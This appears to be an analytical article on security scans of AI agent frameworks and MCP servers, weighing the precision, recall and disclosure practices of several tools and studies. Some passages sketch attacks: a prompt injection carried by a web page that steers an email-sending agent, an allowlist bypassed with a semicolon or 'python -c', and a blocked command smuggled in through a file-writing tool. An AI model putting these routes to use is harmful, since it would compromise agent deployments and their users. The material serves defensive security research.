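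The conflict is clearest at SharkRouter, which markets a gateway that controls what agents may do. Its reports compare each framework with SharkRouter's own product, which gets 91 out of 100, with category scores that the company describes as estimates. VigIA's report projects a gain of 30 points from installing that product. *Warden*, a product announcement by Gabay, applies the same method to rival vendors and gives one, Lakera, a 13. SharkRouter still calls Warden vendor-neutral.

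A commercial interest gives the author a reason to leave every detector on and to count any control the scan doesn't detect as missing, though it doesn't make a finding false. Readers can check the published rules for both choices.

### What maintainers can use

The scans are still useful to the people who run the projects. Anyone can rerun a free scanner with fixed rules and dispute the result, which is how people find the problems with AutoGen's grade. OpenSSF scans a million important projects every week and publishes the data, so users can follow a project over time.

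Maintainers can also run these scanners privately. Warden can check each proposed change on GitHub. It can also save the current findings as a baseline and then show only new ones, which makes a first result of 2,171 findings much less daunting. Drako separates the tools an agent uses from those that nothing refers to.

Some findings show real gaps in basic practice. Warden's report on CrewAI lists 88 places where the code catches an error and does nothing with it, and 75 AI packages that are not pinned to a specific version. Few of these are likely to be vulnerabilities, but each is easy to check, and a silently discarded error can hide a failed security check. According to razashariff, LangChain's community made fixes in response to similar assessments.

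### Reporting before publishing

SharkRouter's public reports give the file and line of individual findings, and the company invites maintainers to send corrections after publication. If a finding is a real vulnerability, attackers can therefore learn of it as soon as the maintainers do.

AI PatchLab (2026) also publishes scans of named projects, but reports critical issues to the maintainers before publishing full details. It runs four existing scanners on a recorded version of the code, then filters out noise and highlights the rest. It published 11 scans between 14 and 21 May 2026.

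Seven of the 11 summaries are detailed enough for a rough count. They cover 701 findings, of which about 21, or 3 percent, survived the filtering. This figure only approximates the scanners' precision, because one surviving item can combine several findings and many of the items are suggestions for better practice. Filtering reduced the findings for PraisonAI, an agent framework, from 489 to five. All 27 findings for Giskard, a testing tool for AI systems, were false. In HolmesGPT, an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems, 93 percent of the 2,143 findings came from test files that its developers had broken on purpose. By Inkog's headline measure, all 11 repositories, including Giskard's, would count as having a finding.

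The shorter lists led to fixes. The maintainers of gptme, an agent program, merged fixes for all three reported items the day after the scan, and the maintainers of PraisonAI fixed all five of theirs within three days. Filtering findings down to such short lists takes time and would be hard to do for 391 repositories.

AI PatchLab's public index lists one issue reported privately to airweave and one to agentic_security, so an attacker can see which two projects to search. AI PatchLab could leave those entries out until the maintainers have released a fix.

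## AgentSecBench: 23,866 code matches and one confirmed vulnerability

Inkog reported findings in 85 percent of the repositories it scanned. The share was higher in Cui's 2026 study, where the study's scanner matched code in 65 of 67 agent repositories, or 97 percent. Cui treats a match only as a place to start looking and separately counts behaviors that controlled tests reproduced. The scanner produced 23,866 matches, and the tests reproduced 22 behaviors, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability.

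Cui named the collection of repositories AgentSecBench and the analysis tool AgentSecGraph. The collection includes coding agents, multi-agent platforms, applications built on frameworks, and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Python is the main language of 51 repositories and TypeScript of seven. Cui excluded duplicates and trivial examples, and chose the repositories without regard to what the tool found in them. The collection isn't a random sample of agent software, and Cui doesn't present it as one.

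Cui identified the exact version of each repository by its commit, a saved state of the project. The version control system Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents.

### From a matched call to a graph

AgentSecGraph first lists every sensitive operation it recognizes, such as running a command, writing a file, reading a password or controlling a browser. The matching is deliberately permissive, so an agent that saves a report to disk gets a match for the write, even if it does nothing else.

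For Python code, the tool then traces the values in each matched call back through earlier assignments until it reaches an input, such as a parameter that the model fills in. If an assignment replaces the value with a constant, the trace stops there. The tool uses adapters for seven families of software, including LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, to recognize which functions a model can call. For TypeScript and JavaScript, it uses a cruder method that follows names through the text.

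This tracing is local, so it can lose track of a value that passes through several functions or miss a tool that the program registers only at runtime.

AgentSecGraph also searches for possible guards, including allowlists, login checks, file path restrictions and sandboxes. It then draws a small graph for each match, in which most edge labels begin with "may". `may_data_depend_on` means that an input may influence the call, and `may_guard` means that a check may restrict it, but the tool proves neither. The graph also shows an effect, such as starting a process, which the tool infers from the type of call without observing it.

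Reproduction is a separate step, which Cui carried out only for selected cases before judging whether each amounted to a vulnerability.

### Three tools with the same call

Cui's example of three tools that contain the same command is easier to follow in code. This is a simple version:

```python
@tool
def run_direct(command: str):
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)

@tool
def run_fixed(command: str):
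    command = "python --version"
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)

ALLOWED = {"python --version", "git status"}

@tool
def run_listed(command: str):
    if command not in ALLOWED:
        raise ValueError("command not allowed")
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The last line is identical in all three functions. In `run_direct`, the model can run anything. In `run_fixed`, it can only get the Python version. In `run_listed`, it can choose between two harmless commands.

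Bandit, a free pattern matcher for Python, has a rule for this call that checks whether the command is text written directly inside the parentheses. If it is, Bandit rates the severity low, and otherwise high. All three tools pass a variable, so all three get a high rating. Moving `"python --version"` from the line above into the call in `run_fixed` would change the rating to low, but the program would behave the same.

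Some pattern matchers do slightly better. The rule *python.lang.security.audit.subprocess-shell-true.subprocess-shell-true* for Semgrep, another free scanner, also skips commands that are fixed text. According to Semgrep's *Constant propagation*, the scanner tracks variables that must hold a constant, so it should skip `run_fixed`, which is harmless. The rule doesn't check for allowlists, so it should flag `run_listed` just as it flags `run_direct`.

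| Tool | Bandit | Semgrep, going by its rule | AgentSecGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_direct` | High severity | Flagged | Data path, no guard |
| `run_fixed` | High severity | Not flagged | No data path |
| `run_listed` | High severity | Flagged | Data path, possible guard |

For `run_listed`, the main connections in AgentSecGraph's output would look roughly like this:

```text
run_listed        contains             subprocess.run
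subprocess.run    may_data_depend_on   command
allowlist check   may_guard            subprocess.run
subprocess.run    may_cause            a new process
```

A maintainer who receives this can immediately check whether the allowlist is adequate, whereas one who receives Bandit's output would first have to find out that there is an allowlist.

### What the matches contain

AgentSecGraph found a data path for 9,821 of the 23,866 matches (41.15 percent) and a possible guard for 3,075 (12.88 percent). The shares vary widely by type of operation.

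| Sensitive operation | Matches | With a data path | With a possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an external tool | 5,344 | 11.28% | 1.37% |
| Writing a file | 5,013 | 84.14% | 12.61% |
| Reading a file | 4,182 | 65.28% | 25.39% |
| Running a command | 2,722 | 34.28% | 11.57% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 1.87% | 2.21% |
| Deleting a file | 583 | 40.31% | 51.29% |
| All 12 types | 23,866 | 41.15% | 12.88% |

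Cui warns that differences such as the 45-fold gap between writing files and controlling a browser reflect the tool's rules and the way people write this code, not the level of danger. A function that writes a file often takes the file's name or contents as a parameter, which a local analysis can trace. Browser commands may get their values from further away.

The 41 percent is also weaker evidence than it sounds. AgentSecGraph found explicit signs of a known agent framework, such as a tool decorator, for only 749 matches. At least 9,072 of the 9,821 paths therefore start from an input that the tool had not linked to a known framework. Some of these inputs surely come from a model, but others may be ordinary function parameters that only the developer's own code fills in.

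Subtracting the guards from the paths also doesn't give the number of unprotected operations, because guards and paths don't always belong to the same match. For file deletion, the tool found 299 possible guards but only 235 paths, so at least 64 of those guards protect calls to which it found no path. The same comparison across all 12 types shows that at least 7,015 paths have no visible guard, while simple subtraction gives 6,746. Each of these paths is a reason to read the code, but many will turn out to be intended features.

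### Why one in 22 is not a rate

The 22 reproduced behaviors come from 13 repositories. Cui classed one as a confirmed vulnerability and one as awaiting disclosure. Cui classed the other 20 as "guarded", meaning that a protection or the software's intended use kept the behavior from counting as a vulnerability under the test conditions.

Five language models rated 150 matches, and Cui used their disagreements to help decide which cases to inspect first, so the 22 were not a random sample. Cui did not count the models' ratings as evidence. Matches that all five models considered obviously dangerous or obviously harmless could have received lower priority. Behaviors that are easy to run in isolation were probably also more likely to be selected.

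Even a random sample of 22 cases would be too small for a precise estimate. With one vulnerability in such a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1 to 23 percent, or from about 27 to 5,400 vulnerabilities among the 23,866 matches.

One in 23,866 is an even worse estimate, because it counts every untested match as safe. It also divides flaws by matches, although one flaw can involve several matches or none. The flaw that Cyata found in LangChain, for example, was a missing step, with no dangerous call on the faulty line.

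Cui doesn't report how often the tool is right or how much it misses. The study includes a list of 344 operations from two repositories for measuring part of this, and a fixed rule for comparing the tool's output with the list. But independent reviewers haven't finished labeling the list, and the evaluation program doesn't produce a score until they do. This is a good design because it removes the temptation to publish a score based on only part of the list.

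The 22 cases do support a narrower claim: in at least 20 of them, reproducing the behavior did not establish a vulnerability.

### How much context each view kept

Cui also tested whether the graphs preserve the information a reviewer needs, using nine cases from two repositories held out during the method's development. Cui ran the code for five cases, with a harmless replacement for the real effect, and established the behavior of the other four from the source code alone.

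Each case had five facts to preserve, for a total of 45 across all cases: the operation, its effect, the path from the input, the trust boundary the input crosses, and whether there is a guard. Cui then compared three ways of presenting the same match.

| View | Facts kept | Share | Guards shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation only | 9 of 45 | 20.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Operation and effect | 18 of 45 | 40.0% | 0 of 5 |
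| Full graph | 41 of 45 | 91.1% | 5 of 5 |

The design determines the first two scores, whatever the code looks like. A view that contains only the operation keeps one of five facts, and a view that adds the effect keeps two. These rows show what a reviewer loses by looking at the operation alone.

The third row is more informative, because the tool had to recover the remaining facts from the code. It found the path and the boundary in all nine cases and the guard in all five cases that had one. Nine cases from two projects are too few to predict how it would do elsewhere, and the score measures the information kept, not how many vulnerabilities the tool would detect.

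The four facts are missing because the graph can't express the absence of a guard, which Cui had established in each case. The graph leaves the guard out, just as it would if the tool had failed to recognize one. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether there is no guard or the tool didn't find one, and this is probably the most important distinction in a security review.

### Guards that fail, and guards outside the code

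A `may_guard` edge tells a reviewer where to look, because a guard can be present and useless. Suppose that the developer of `run_listed` wanted to permit more commands and checked only the first word:

```python
if command.split()[0] not in {"git", "python"}:
    raise ValueError("command not allowed")
```

A scanner could still reasonably record this as an allowlist. But a shell uses semicolons to separate commands, so `git status; rm notes.txt` passes the check and deletes a file. The attacker doesn't need the semicolon, because `python -c` runs whatever code follows it.

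The opposite also happens. One of the two repositories in the nine-case test is WinRemote MCP, a server that lets an agent control a Windows computer. Cui recorded no guard for three of its functions: running shell commands, launching applications and running network diagnostics. Yet WinRemote MCP's *Windows Remote MCP Server*, the documentation for version 0.4.21, describes several restrictions on the shell tool and the application launcher:

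- The server keeps both tools switched off unless the person starting it turns them on.
- By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer.
- It refuses to open itself to other computers without a login, unless the user explicitly overrides this.
- The user can limit access to a list of network addresses.

The user controls all of these when starting the server. None has to appear near the line that runs the command, so a trace that works backward from that line through local assignments can easily miss them. The snapshot Cui examined may have had fewer of these protections than version 0.4.21, but such a trace can miss any guard of this kind just as easily.

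How well these guards work depends on the settings a user chooses. By default, WinRemote MCP won't run shell commands at all, but if a user enables every tool and overrides the login requirement, the same code will run commands for anyone who can reach the server. Other protections, such as a company firewall or a user account with few permissions, are outside the repository, so reading the repository can't reveal them.

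For the same reason, Cui's 20 guarded cases are guarded only under the test conditions, and a different setting could turn one of them into a vulnerability. Maintainers can reduce this uncertainty by stating in their threat model which settings they consider safe, and anyone reporting a flaw should state which settings they used.

### Why the scanner's version matters

An early version of Cui's scanner found 531 matches in five of the repositories. A later version found 508 in the same five, at the same commits, because Cui had changed which languages the scanner's rules applied to and had begun to use the parsed structure of the code to filter out some matches.

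The drop of 23 matches is only about 4 percent, but if the repositories had also changed between the two scans, a reader might have credited the maintainers with removing 23 risky operations. More than 23 matches may also have changed, since a new scanner version that dropped 60 old matches and added 37 new ones would produce the same drop. Cui therefore kept the old list of 531 unchanged and separate from the new scanner's results.

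Anyone who publishes scan results should record the version of the code and the version of the scanner, including its rules. Common tools make this easy. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, the standard-format results file from the company's CodeQL scanner contains the scanner's release number and the rules it ran. To measure real change over time, a researcher can run the newest scanner on both the old and the new code. Half of Cui's repositories took less than ten seconds each to scan, so repeating old scans takes little time.

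A finding also needs to state which version of the code was scanned, because otherwise the maintainers can't tell whether they have already dealt with it. For example, an earlier release of WinRemote MCP lists the application launcher among the tools that are on by default. Version 0.4.20 moved it to the group that is off, so the claim that an agent can launch programs by default was no longer true.

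### An undisclosed case in a public dataset

The paper includes the case awaiting disclosure in its totals but does not name the project or describe the behavior. Cui is withholding the reproduction details until there is a fix or a coordinated publication, and does not count the case as a confirmed vulnerability. This is sensible, because the maintainers may know of a guard that Cui missed.

The large number of matches makes this case somewhat harder for an attacker to find, though less than the total suggests. An attacker could run the tool and keep only the command matches with a data path and no visible guard. At least 618 of the 2,722 command matches fit that description, and a language model could read that many short pieces of code fairly quickly. The attacker would still have to reproduce the behavior, which takes far more effort than the scan.

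The nine-case comparison needed more caution. It names both projects and lists "shell command execution" in WinRemote MCP beside a label meaning that there is no guard. Cui adds that none of the entries is a claim of a vulnerability, but a reader who skips that sentence will probably read the WinRemote MCP entry as one. Describing the server's launch settings at the commit Cui examined would have been fairer to the maintainers.

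Cui doesn't say which project has the one confirmed vulnerability or which versions it affects, and doesn't identify a fix, so people who run any of the 67 programs can't tell whether they need to update.

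## AgentFlow: error rates across 5,399 agent programs

Cui's study does not establish how often its scanner is right or how much it misses. Wang and colleagues estimated both for AgentFlow, which they described in July 2026 and ran on 5,399 agent programs. They checked 100 of its findings by hand, then 100 agents it had not flagged. None of the community scanners came with that second check.

### Two agents and an email tool

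The paper's example program uses OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework. One agent searches the web, another can send email, and they share a memory. Cut down, it looks like this:

```python
memory = SQLiteSession("research")

@function_tool
def web_search(query: str) -> str: ...

send_email = HostedMCPTool({"server_label": "email",
                            "require_approval": "always"})

ops = Agent(name="Ops", instructions="...", tools=[send_email])
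research = Agent(name="Research", instructions="...",
                 tools=[web_search], handoffs=[ops])

await Runner.run(research, "Find the news and email Alice", session=memory)
```

The developer puts `send_email` in a list, and the framework calls it later if the model selects it, so no line of this program calls the tool. Similarly, the `handoffs` list permits the `research` agent to pass the task to `ops`, but the code contains no direct call between them.

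Ordinary static analysis follows function calls and assignments, so it can't trace the program through either list. It has the same problem with the decorator `@function_tool`, which registers `web_search` as a tool without any visible call to it.

AgentFlow has rules for what each framework does with such code. It recognizes that `Agent(...)` creates an agent and that `tools=[...]` gives it tools. It then traces each name back to its definition, so `send_email` in the list leads to the line with the approval setting. For this program, the resulting graph contains these links, among others:

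```text
research     may hand off to     ops
research     may send data to    ops
research     may write to        memory
memory       may be read by      ops
ops          may call            send_email, after approval
```

An attacker could hide an instruction in a web page that `research` reads. The instruction can reach `ops` through the handoff or the shared memory and influence the address and text of an email. The approval rule then holds the email until a person agrees to send it.

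AgentFlow searches for such routes with a query over the graph. It reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* when all of these hold:

- Data can flow from *p* to *a*, directly or through other agents and memory.
- Control can pass from *a* to *c*.
- *a* can supply the arguments of *c*.

The query as defined still matches the guarded email tool, because it includes routes that pass through an approval rule. It also doesn't check whether an outsider can write to the prompt. The instructions of both agents can influence `ops`, so this small program would produce at least two findings about one email tool.

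### 238 programs and 4,357 findings

AgentFlow flagged 238 of the 5,399 programs, or 4.4 percent. That is far below the 85 and 97 percent that Inkog and Cui reported, partly because AgentFlow requires a whole route, not just a matching line of code. The flagged programs had 4,357 findings, an average of 18 each. In 129 programs, a prompt could influence a tool that sends data outside. The other main groups were file access (74 programs), database queries (42) and running commands or code (41), and some programs fell into several groups.

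Wang and colleagues give the number of flagged programs for each framework, from which it is easy to work out rates.

| Framework | Programs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% |

The error rates depend partly on how well AgentFlow covers each framework, so they aren't enough to conclude that CrewAI is the safest choice. AgentFlow's rules cover 12 constructs that pass data around in OpenAI's SDK, four in CrewAI and three in LangChain and LangGraph. A link that the tool doesn't recognize can't produce a finding. Developers may also choose different frameworks for different jobs, which could affect the rates.

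### Causes of the false alarms and the misses

Two of the researchers read the source code behind the sampled cases. They upheld 73 of the 100 findings. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a real data path from a prompt to a tool, but the tool did something that the researchers considered harmless:

- 13 reached files without writing or deleting anything.
- 7 only read from a database.
- 5 led to a restricted calculator that could not run general code.

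AgentFlow traced the path correctly in 98 of 100 cases. It mistakenly treated opening a file to read it like opening one to overwrite it. Its developers could fix this with a more precise list of sensitive operations.

I would not call all 13 file cases harmless, though, and neither would many maintainers.

An attacker can steal passwords without writing anything, by getting an agent to read a password file and repeat its contents. Counting those 13 findings as real would raise the share of correct findings from 73 to 86 percent without any change to the tool.

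AgentFlow also missed a risk in nine of the 100 unflagged agents, all of which had powerful tools. Some developers wrapped commands in their own functions, attached tools while the program was running or wrote their own code to coordinate agents. Others used LangGraph features that AgentFlow didn't recognize. These misses are harder to fix than the false alarms, because custom code can take any form and each form may need a new rule.

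Both checks consisted of reading code. An upheld finding therefore has better support than a raw one, but it is still not a reproduction.

### What a sample of 100 can show

The 73 upheld findings put AgentFlow's precision at 73 percent. Another sample of 100 findings would probably have given a slightly different figure. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* cases, the usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

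√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.73 × 0.27/100) ≈ 0.044

About 95 percent of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives a range of roughly 64 to 82 percent. This simple method works badly for small shares. If the researchers had found no misses at all, it would have given a range of exactly zero to zero, as if 100 cases could rule out any miss anywhere. Wilson's formula avoids that problem (*z* is 1.96):

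(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The range is about 64 to 81 percent for precision and 5 to 16 percent for the missed-case rate, which is the share of unflagged items that have the flaw. Halving the width of either range would take about four times as many checks.

Both ranges assume that the cases are independent, but findings from the same program often aren't. If AgentFlow wrongly flags one calculator that ten prompts can reach, it may raise ten false alarms. A sample of 100 findings with several from one program contains less information than 100 independent cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

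### Findings, agents and programs

The 73 percent is a share of findings. If the sample was random, about 3,180 of the 4,357 findings are correct, with a range of roughly 2,770 to 3,520.

Taking 73 percent of the 238 programs, which gives 174, doesn't show how many are vulnerable, because the 73 percent is the share of findings that are correct and a program needs only one correct finding to have a problem. If ten programs had ten findings each, and 73 correct findings were spread evenly among them, all ten programs would have a problem. If one program had 73 correct findings and 27 others had one false alarm each, the precision would still be 73 percent, but only one program in 28 would have a problem. To estimate the number of affected programs, the researchers would have had to sample programs and check the findings in each.

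Even that number would not be a count of vulnerable programs. If someone runs an agent on their own computer and gives it only their own text, the agent may have a risky data path that no attacker can reach.

### How rare misses can outnumber the findings

The missed-case rate uses yet another unit, unflagged agents with powerful tools, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many of these there are. An invented example shows why that total matters.

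Suppose AgentFlow flags 300 agents and does not flag 3,000 others that have powerful tools. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the 73 percent figure applies to agents.

| Group | Agents | Share with a real risk | Agents with a real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 73% | 219 |
| Not flagged | 3,000 | 9% | 270 |

The tool finds 219 of the 489 risky agents, so its recall, the share of risky agents it finds, is 45 percent. About 91 percent of the agents it does not flag are not risky. If 5 percent of the unflagged agents were risky, recall would be 59 percent, and if 16 percent were, it would be 31 percent.

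The hypothetical total of 3,000 is not unreasonably high. AgentFlow found 738 agents in 59 programs from one of the study's test samples, so the full collection may well contain tens of thousands. The share of programs flagged, 4.4 percent, could therefore be too high because of false alarms or too low because of misses, and the audit can't show which effect is larger.

### Which programs the scan covers

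Wang and colleagues found their programs by searching GitHub for Python code that imports one of the five frameworks. They excluded copies, archived projects, repositories in which they recognized no agent code, and finished agent products such as Claude Code. They took the latest version of each remaining repository.

The scan therefore covers programs built on frameworks, not the frameworks themselves. The 133 flagged LangChain and LangGraph programs don't represent 133 flaws in those libraries. In most cases, the program's developer probably chose the tool and decided whether to guard it. The scan also doesn't cover private company code, which may be written more or less carefully.

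Choosing projects differently gives very different results. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, including products such as OpenAI's Codex. In 148 of them (94 percent), a command could change the host computer's processes or environment. AgentFlow flagged command or code execution in under 1 percent of its programs.

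Both figures can be right. Popular coding agents exist largely to run commands, while a program that imports LangChain may only answer questions about documents. The studies also measured different things. Dai and colleagues recorded what a project can do, and 137 of those 148 projects had some form of approval or authorization. They call their collection a fixed sample, not a census, and they don't present their risk scenarios as confirmed vulnerabilities.

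### Trend Micro's estimate for 19,000 MCP servers

Researchers have scanned far more MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, than agent programs. Some have tried to estimate how many servers across the whole ecosystem are vulnerable.

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe a sweep of about 19,000 public repositories by the security company Trend Micro. They narrowed the results in stages:

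| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the code and reports flaws | 17,558 |
| The same model removes obvious errors | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| A different model checks the sample | 438 |
| People check what remains | 93 |

People confirmed 21 percent of what the last model kept, and 4.1 percent of the sample. More than half of the 438 failed because the model ignored the context. For example, it reported that an attacker could write to a database through a flaw when the server already let any user write to it.

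Oliveira and Fiser then multiplied the 4.1 percent by 19,000 repositories, which gave about 770, and widened this to a range of 600 to 1,650. They call the result vulnerabilities in one place and repositories in another. But the 4.1 percent is a share of candidate findings, so they should have multiplied it by the 15,000 candidates, which gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The 93 confirmed cases came from 68 repositories, so the same scaling suggests at most about 450 affected repositories, and fewer if more of the vulnerabilities share a repository.

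The larger uncertainty is how many real vulnerabilities the models discarded. The last model discarded 1,849 of the 2,287 candidates, and nobody checked how many of those were real. If one in 20 was, the model discarded about as many vulnerabilities as people confirmed. The top of the published range assumes that the model kept at least 60 percent of the real cases. That implies a missed-case rate, the share of discarded candidates that were real, of at most about 3.4 percent. AgentFlow's rate was 9 percent. The tools are too different to apply that figure here, but it shows that 3.4 percent is not an especially cautious assumption. The estimate also leaves out every flaw that the first model failed to report.

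TrendAI's follow-up, *Stars Don't Save You*, compares the results with each server's popularity. It reports "confirmed security issues" in 2,259 of 9,695 servers, or 23 percent, well above the earlier estimate. The figure is higher partly because the follow-up counts a lack of authentication, which the first study did not treat as a vulnerability and which accounts for 2,054 of the 4,982 issues.

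TrendAI found about the same average number of issues per server regardless of stars, and almost no difference between servers with and without a directory's verification badge. This is a reasonable warning against trusting stars, but weaker evidence that popularity and security are unrelated, because false alarms spread across all the servers could hide a real difference.

### The 253 vulnerabilities in 118 servers

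*Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reported on 13 October 2026 that the flaws affected 118 MCP servers. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) had published the original study, *ToFu*, four days earlier. They ran the servers rather than only reading their code.

ToFu infers each argument's purpose from the tool's description, then calls the tool with hostile values. If the description restricts a tool to one folder, ToFu tries file paths outside it. The tool may open a file outside the folder and report success, so ToFu checks for behavior that violates the description as well as for crashes.

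It produced 508 candidates, which the researchers reduced to 253 by reproducing them, reading the code and merging duplicates. They mostly call these "bugs", and the breakdown explains why that is the better word:

| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeats outside text in the output without making it safe | 115 |
| Reaches files outside the permitted area | 64 |
| Lets outside text forge or distort log entries | 58 |
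| Makes requests to addresses it should refuse | 7 |
| Leaks data | 5 |
| Runs an attacker's operating system command | 3 |
| Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

Unsafe output and log entries make up 68 percent of the total. They can do harm if another program trusts the text, but they are much less serious than flaws that let a stranger run commands. Divya notes that the study did not confirm an attack on every affected deployment, though the headline omits this.

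The 118 servers are 43 percent of the 273 that Ananto and colleagues tested. The team could only test servers that started without credentials or outside services it lacked, so this percentage is not an estimate for all MCP servers. In three later full runs, only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools executed.

### The same servers under six tools

Ananto and colleagues also ran five other tools on the same 273 servers. Since the code is the same, the differences in results must come from the tools.

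| Check | Servers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP, attacks its agent confirmed | 11 | 4% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 46 | 17% |
| VIPER-MCP, possible data paths | 48 | 18% |
| ToolFuzz, which looks for tools that malfunction | 92 | 34% |
| CodeQL | 95 | 35% |
| ToFu | 118 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reviewing each tool | 119 | 44% |
| At least one of the six tools | 206 | 75% |

One tool flagged 4 percent of these servers, another flagged 44 percent, and 75 percent had at least one finding, so someone could accurately report any of these figures. Similar totals can also mislead, because the tools may have flagged different servers. ToFu and Claude flagged almost the same number, but they had only 71 servers in common. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about 51.

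Whether a server counts as vulnerable can depend on the definition used. One server offers a tool that runs AppleScript, a language for controlling a Mac. VIPER-MCP's agent used the tool to read a system file and counted this as a successful attack. ToFu ran the tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alarm, because the tool is meant to run scripts.

Different definitions of a real finding probably also explain much of the gap between Trend Micro's sweep and a November one that covered fewer servers but produced more reports. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 10,121 servers and got 27,123 reports. They tested 150 reports from 100 servers in an isolated environment and reproduced the predicted effect in 124, or 83 percent. If that share held for all the reports, there would be more than two real findings per server, about 70 times the rate in the Trend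 Micro sweep. But Zha and colleagues confirmed a report when they could reproduce its effect, while Trend Micro's reviewers rejected many flaws that gave an attacker nothing new. Zha and colleagues warn that their totals count the tool's reports and don't measure how common vulnerabilities are.

Their scan did find a kind of flaw that most other scans miss. In one example, a server blocks dangerous commands, such as the one for deleting files, but also has a separate tool that writes files. An attacker can write a blocked command into a script, then run the script. The functions that run commands and write files don't call each other, so, as with OpenAI's handoffs, the code has no link for an ordinary analyzer to follow. Such combinations made up 31 percent of the reports, and the researchers confirmed 19 of the 20 they tested.

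Results from other scans differ just as widely. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89 percent of servers as risky, a result that the study's authors considered unreliable. Schipper's scanner put 63 percent of servers in its lowest risk band.

Repository scans can't show how people have set up their servers, as with WinRemote MCP's launch settings. *Exposed by Design* (2026) makes this objection to three earlier studies and instead tests 414 live servers on the internet. These tests show which access controls work in practice, but only for servers that anyone can reach.

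### Agent Audit and AgentLens

Two other tools have published accuracy figures that look easy to compare with AgentFlow's. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a static analyzer that checks Python agent code and configuration files and looks for leaked credentials. In 22 test samples, it found 40 of 42 known flaws (95 percent recall) and raised six false alarms (87 percent precision).

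*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines reading an agent program's code with running it. The tool, published in November, draws a graph of the program, picks out possible attack paths, and tries each one in a conversation with the running program. It tested 70 paths in five coding agents and triggered 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers.

| Tool | Result | What the researchers tested |
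|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 73 of 100 findings upheld | Findings from public programs, checked by reading |
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 flaws found, 6 false alarms | Samples prepared by the tool's developers |
| AgentLens | 44 of 70 paths triggered | Five coding agents, checked by running them |
| AgentLens | 15 of 20 flaws found | Published flaws in one version of OpenClaw, an agent program |

These results are not comparable. AgentLens reports a vulnerability only after triggering it, so the 63 percent of paths it triggered is not its precision. On the OpenClaw test, it raised no false alarms and found 15 of 20 flaws, all of which had already been published. That is a recall of 75 percent, but with so few flaws, the 95 percent interval runs from about 53 to 89 percent.

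Agent Audit's precision depends heavily on its test samples, which contain almost two flaws each. Suppose a scanner finds 40 of 42 flaws and wrongly flags one in 100 harmless pieces of code. With 600 harmless pieces, it raises six false alarms, and its precision is 87 percent. With 60,000 and the same 42 flaws, it raises 600 false alarms, and its precision falls to 6 percent. Real repositories are more like the second case.

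Zhang and colleagues also chose which flaws to include. Ten of the 42 concern MCP configuration, which Semgrep and Bandit were not built to check, so the comparison favors Agent Audit. Bandit's 11 hits and 26 misses add up to 37 flaws, not 42.

Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens and Agent Audit on two real programs, which is the closest thing to a shared test of the two tools. On Langflow, a program for building agents, they confirmed 11 vulnerabilities reported by AgentLens and none reported by Agent Audit. On the coding agent Aider, they confirmed eight from AgentLens and three from Agent Audit. Agent Audit's false reports included dummy keys in test files, which it flagged as leaked credentials.

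This result usefully qualifies the recall of 95 percent, but it has limits. The developers of one of the tools ran the comparison, and they counted only flaws they could confirm in practice, which favors a tool that runs the software. They also acknowledge that they can't tell how many vulnerabilities in the five coding agents remain undiscovered. A fairer test would run all three tools on the same versions of the same programs and check the results against a list of flaws compiled by someone other than the tools' developers.

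## Audits that also ran the frameworks

While AgentFlow and the MCP scanners examined what developers had built, two other audits examined the underlying frameworks. In both, the researchers ran the software as well as reading its code.

### Eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks

At the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented 11 vulnerabilities they had found in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). Porat had earlier found the flaw in LangChain's core library while working for Cyata, which Check Point has since bought.

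The talk covered only part of their work. In the Claroty podcast episode *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal counts 21 reported findings and 12 CVE numbers for the whole project, which also included the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare.

Most of the flaws belong to types that programmers have known for decades. In server-side request forgery, for example, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft's framework all had unsafe deserialization, meaning they rebuilt objects from saved data without making sure the data was their own.

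Porat and Tal's reports on five of the frameworks had these results:

| Framework | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Outside data could pass for the library's own stored objects | Fixed, one CVE for the Python library, $4,000 |
| LangGraph | Two database injections, unsafe loading of saved state | Fixed, three CVEs |
| CrewAI | Weak fallback sandbox, unchecked file paths and web addresses | Fixed, four CVEs |
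| Microsoft Agent Framework | Unsafe loading of saved state | Fixed, no CVE, $10,000 |
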